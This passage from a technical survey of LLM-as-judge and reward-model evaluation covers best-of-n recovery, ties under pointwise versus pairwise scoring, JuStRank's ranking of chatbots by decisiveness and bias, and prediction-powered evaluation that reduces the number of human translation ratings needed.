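recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks),

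with each quality averaged over all prompts. A judge that picks at random has a recovery of 0%, and a perfect one has 100%. Recovery can also be negative. In the earlier example, the four answers had true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, with an average of 0.7425. A judge that picks the second-best answer has a recovery of (0.70 − 0.7425) / (0.90 − 0.7425) = −27%. Random picking does better because it finds the excellent answer a quarter of the time.

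GPT-5 reached only 21% on this measure, despite a pooled correlation of 0.47. It found the best of four answers on 31.6% of prompts, not far above the 25% expected by chance. Ties explain much of this, because the judge gave two answers the same score in about two thirds of comparisons. It was right 67.6% of the time when neither its scores nor the reference scores were tied, but only 55.2% of the time when its ties were counted as coin flips.

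Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one alone.

| 7,000 pairs of answers | Ties | Recovery, best of two |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores from 0 to 100 | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

The judge had given equal scores to both answers in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When asked to compare the two answers, it nearly always chose one and was right 78.5% of the time. It could evidently tell many of these answers apart, even though it had scored them equally.

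The improvement may be smaller in practice. The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which raises recovery. Choosing between two answers is also easier than choosing among four, and Landesberg reports that direct comparison did not always help in stricter best-of-four tests with a limited number of comparisons. The candidates in the main experiment came from two language models under different instructions, and a check with answers from a single generator covered only 24 prompts. The best-of-k curves in Preference Proxy Evaluations use a single generator for each prompt, but they measure only whether answers are correct.

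Ties can also matter more than accuracy in training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges check answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. The judge either marked whether the answer met each criterion or rated it from 0 to 10. They trained the policy with GRPO, using eight answers per question. If six of the answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied and give the policy no information about which answer is better.

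With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. Yet policies trained on ratings scored higher than those trained on verdicts in seven of eight comparisons. The average gain was only about 0.01 with a maximum score of 1, and several of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. With a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, policies trained on ratings scored higher in only three of eight comparisons, even though ratings also reduced ties with that judge. Finer scores probably help only if the judge can reliably tell apart outputs that differ slightly in quality.

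### Ranking 63 chatbots

Ties matter less when the task is to rank whole systems. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 judges at ranking 63 chatbots that had answered the same 500 difficult prompts. Eight of the judges were reward models, and the other 40 were ten LLMs, each used with four different judging prompts. The LLM had to give a score from 0 to 100, choose a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", say whether the response was good (with the probability of "yes" used as the score), or compare the response with a fixed answer from an early version of GPT-4.

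Each judge's scores produced a ranking of the chatbots. Kendall's tau measured how closely that ranking agreed with the one from Chatbot Arena votes, which covered 59 of the 63 chatbots. Qwen2.5-72B did best with a tau of 0.83, which means it put about 91% of chatbot pairs in the same order as the human votes, if ties are rare. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.82, level with GPT-4o and slightly ahead of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. A reward model trained on pairs of single answers can evidently still rank systems well.

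Gera and colleagues compared their results with accuracies on the first RewardBench and found that better judges of single answers were not always better at ranking systems. They note that the mismatch could also arise because their prompts for LLMs differed slightly from RewardBench's, or because developers may have tuned newer reward models to RewardBench.

Preference Proxy Evaluations offers another comparison, because five of its reward models also appear in JuStRank.

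| Reward model | Accuracy on votes, PPE | Spearman, ranking of 20 models, PPE | Tau, ranking of 59 chatbots, JuStRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 0.778 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 0.712 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 0.717 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 0.763 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 0.765 |

The rank correlation between the first column and the last is exactly zero. Five reward models are far too few to establish that the two abilities are unrelated, and the two tests may have used different versions of Skywork's model. OffsetBias comes last of the five in one ranking test and second in the other, so a good result on one set of systems may not carry over to another.

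Another weakness of the JuStRank comparison is that the judges and the voters assessed different texts, because Chatbot Arena did not release the prompts and answers behind the votes. The judges instead assessed answers to prompts from a collection designed to resemble the voters' prompts.

### Decisiveness and bias toward particular systems

To see how judges arrive at their rankings, Gera and colleagues compared judges' win rates with win rates from human votes for 968 pairs of chatbots. A judge's win rate for chatbot 1 against chatbot 2 is the share of prompts on which it scores chatbot 1 higher, leaving out ties.

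Many judges exaggerated. Where humans preferred the stronger chatbot about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B usually preferred it more than 90% of the time. The researchers call this decisiveness and measure it by fitting a curve with one parameter, α, that turns human win rates into the judge's. (The curve is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution whose two parameters both equal α.) With α = 1, the two win rates are the same. With α = 2, a human win rate of w becomes

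3w² − 2w³,

so 0.80 becomes 0.90. With α = 4, it becomes 0.97. Values below 1 pull win rates towards 0.5.

A judge's decisiveness does not hurt its ranking, since exaggerating a lead does not change which chatbot is ahead. It can help, because a wider gap is detectable with fewer prompts. But it makes the win rate a misleading estimate of how often users will prefer one chatbot to another. The average squared error of a judge's win rates had almost no relation to the quality of its ranking (r = −0.19). Gera and colleagues could not determine how much of the exaggeration comes from the judges, because human votes come from many people with different tastes, which would also pull the human win rates towards 0.5.

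Bias does distort rankings. For each chatbot, the researchers took the judge's win rate minus the rate the fitted curve predicts from the human votes, and averaged this difference over the chatbot's opponents. Without the curve, every decisive judge would seem biased in favour of strong chatbots. Suppose humans prefer a chatbot 80% of the time and a judge with α = 2 prefers it 95% of the time. The curve predicts 90%, so decisiveness accounts for 10 points of the difference, and the other 5 count as bias. δ, the standard deviation of these biases over all chatbots, measures how unevenly a judge treats them.

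| Judge | Tau | Decisiveness α | Bias δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, reward model | 0.819 | 1.84 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, verbal labels | 0.817 | 4.76 | 0.079 |
| Mistral Large, 0–100 score | 0.809 | 3.01 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, probability of "yes" | 0.741 | 0.60 | 0.061 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, verbal labels | 0.722 | 3.90 | 0.120 |
| Mistral Large, probability of "yes" | 0.369 | 1.17 | 0.123 |

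Over all 48 judges, tau had a correlation of 0.55 with decisiveness and −0.56 with bias. Forty of the judges are the same ten LLMs with different prompts, so both figures are less certain than they would be with 48 independent judges. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, which many of them put first, and underrated GPT-4-0613, which came 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. A few LLMs also favoured themselves, but not consistently across prompts.

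When several judges share a bias, combining them doesn't remove it. In Han and Kim's experiment with nine chatbots, the majority vote of five judges ranked 32 of 36 pairs in the same order as humans did, while each of the two best judges alone matched the human order on 34. Voting brought no visible benefit, though the difference is too small to show that it does harm.

The prompt mattered nearly as much as the choice of LLM. Mistral Large went from one of the best judges to the worst of all 48 when the researchers used its probability of saying yes instead of a score. Comparing each answer with a fixed GPT-4 answer gave an average tau of 0.71, against 0.75 for scores from 0 to 100. Landesberg found that comparisons beat scores, but in that study the judge compared the two candidates with each other, and the main benefit was breaking ties on single prompts. Breaking ties helps much less when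 there are 500 prompts per chatbot.

The 63 chatbots range from very small models to the strongest of mid-2024, so many pairs of them are easy to order. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Progress Illusion* that such tests differ substantially from how developers use judges, so they test judges on systems of similar ability. The same concern arose in machine translation, where high correlations at WMT 2019 depended on a few very weak systems.

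### Using an evaluator to save human ratings

A biased evaluator can still be useful if people rate some of the outputs and the evaluator scores many more. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi use this approach to estimate how much better human raters would judge one translation system to be than another. Their method, prediction-powered evaluation, starts from the human ratings and uses the evaluator only to correct for chance in which segments people rated.

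Write h for the difference between the two systems' human scores on a segment and m for the difference between their evaluator scores. The estimate is

average h on rated segments + λ × (average m on unrated segments − average m on rated segments),

where λ is a weight. Suppose people rate 100 segments and prefer system 1 by 1.0 point on average. The evaluator prefers system 1 by 3.0 points on those segments but by only 2.6 on 10,000 others. The rated segments were apparently a little kind to system 1. With λ = 0.5, the estimate becomes 1.0 + 0.5 × (2.6 − 3.0) = 0.8. The evaluator clearly overrates system 1, but it does so in both averages, so the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

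The amount saved depends on how closely h and m vary together. If there are so many unrated segments that their average is practically exact, the estimate from L rated segments has a variance of

variance of (h − λm) / L.

The best λ is the covariance of h and m divided by the variance of m. With that value, the variance of the estimate becomes

(1 − r²) × variance of h / L,

where r is the Pearson correlation between h and m over segments. Human ratings alone give a variance of (variance of h) / L. The combined method therefore reaches the same precision with only 1 − r² times as many ratings, and r² is the share saved. The researchers average r² over all pairs of systems and call the result the prediction-powered saving ratio. A value of 0.4 means that 300 rated segments do the work of 500.

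Both simplifications in that figure matter. With L rated segments and a limited number U of unrated ones, the variance falls by r² × U / (L + U), so 200 rated and 800 unrated segments would reduce it by 32% instead of 40%. The average can also hide large differences between pairs of systems. Correlations of 0.9 on one pair and 0.1 on another give an average saving ratio of 0.41, but the evaluator saves 81% of the ratings on the first pair and 1% on the second.

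To test the method, the researchers took six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024 in which people had rated every output, hid most of the ratings and tried to recover the true differences. They computed 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true difference 95% of the time. Intervals based only on GEMBA, a prompted LLM judge, contained it about 30% of the time. These intervals were very narrow because GEMBA had scored hundreds of segments, but its bias shifted many of the intervals away from the true difference. Intervals that combined GEMBA with human ratings contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone.

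BLEU also narrowed the intervals, but much less than the trained metric MetricX did. With few rated segments, the standard significance test could too often find differences that did not exist. A version that shuffles the signs of the differences was more reliable.

The saving ratio separates evaluators well. On the 2022 English–German data, it showed significant differences between 412 of 465 pairs of metrics, compared with 306 for soft pairwise accuracy. Although it is meant for comparing systems, it ranks evaluators more like the segment-level measures than the system-level ones, and most like Pairwise Difference Pearson. This is because its formula uses differences on single segments, not systems' average scores. If an evaluator added 10 points to every output of one system, it would look badly biased in JuStRank, but its saving ratio would stay the same because adding a constant does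 not change a correlation.

Squaring r also discards its sign. If an evaluator reverses every human preference, r is −1 and its saving ratio is a perfect 1. This is reasonable for saving human ratings, because λ becomes negative and corrects the reversal. But best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning have no human ratings to make that correction. The same evaluator would pick the worst candidate every time, and as a reward it would train the policy to write the answers people like least. Anyone reusing an evaluator with a high saving ratio for those purposes should first check the signs of the correlations, which the same data provide.
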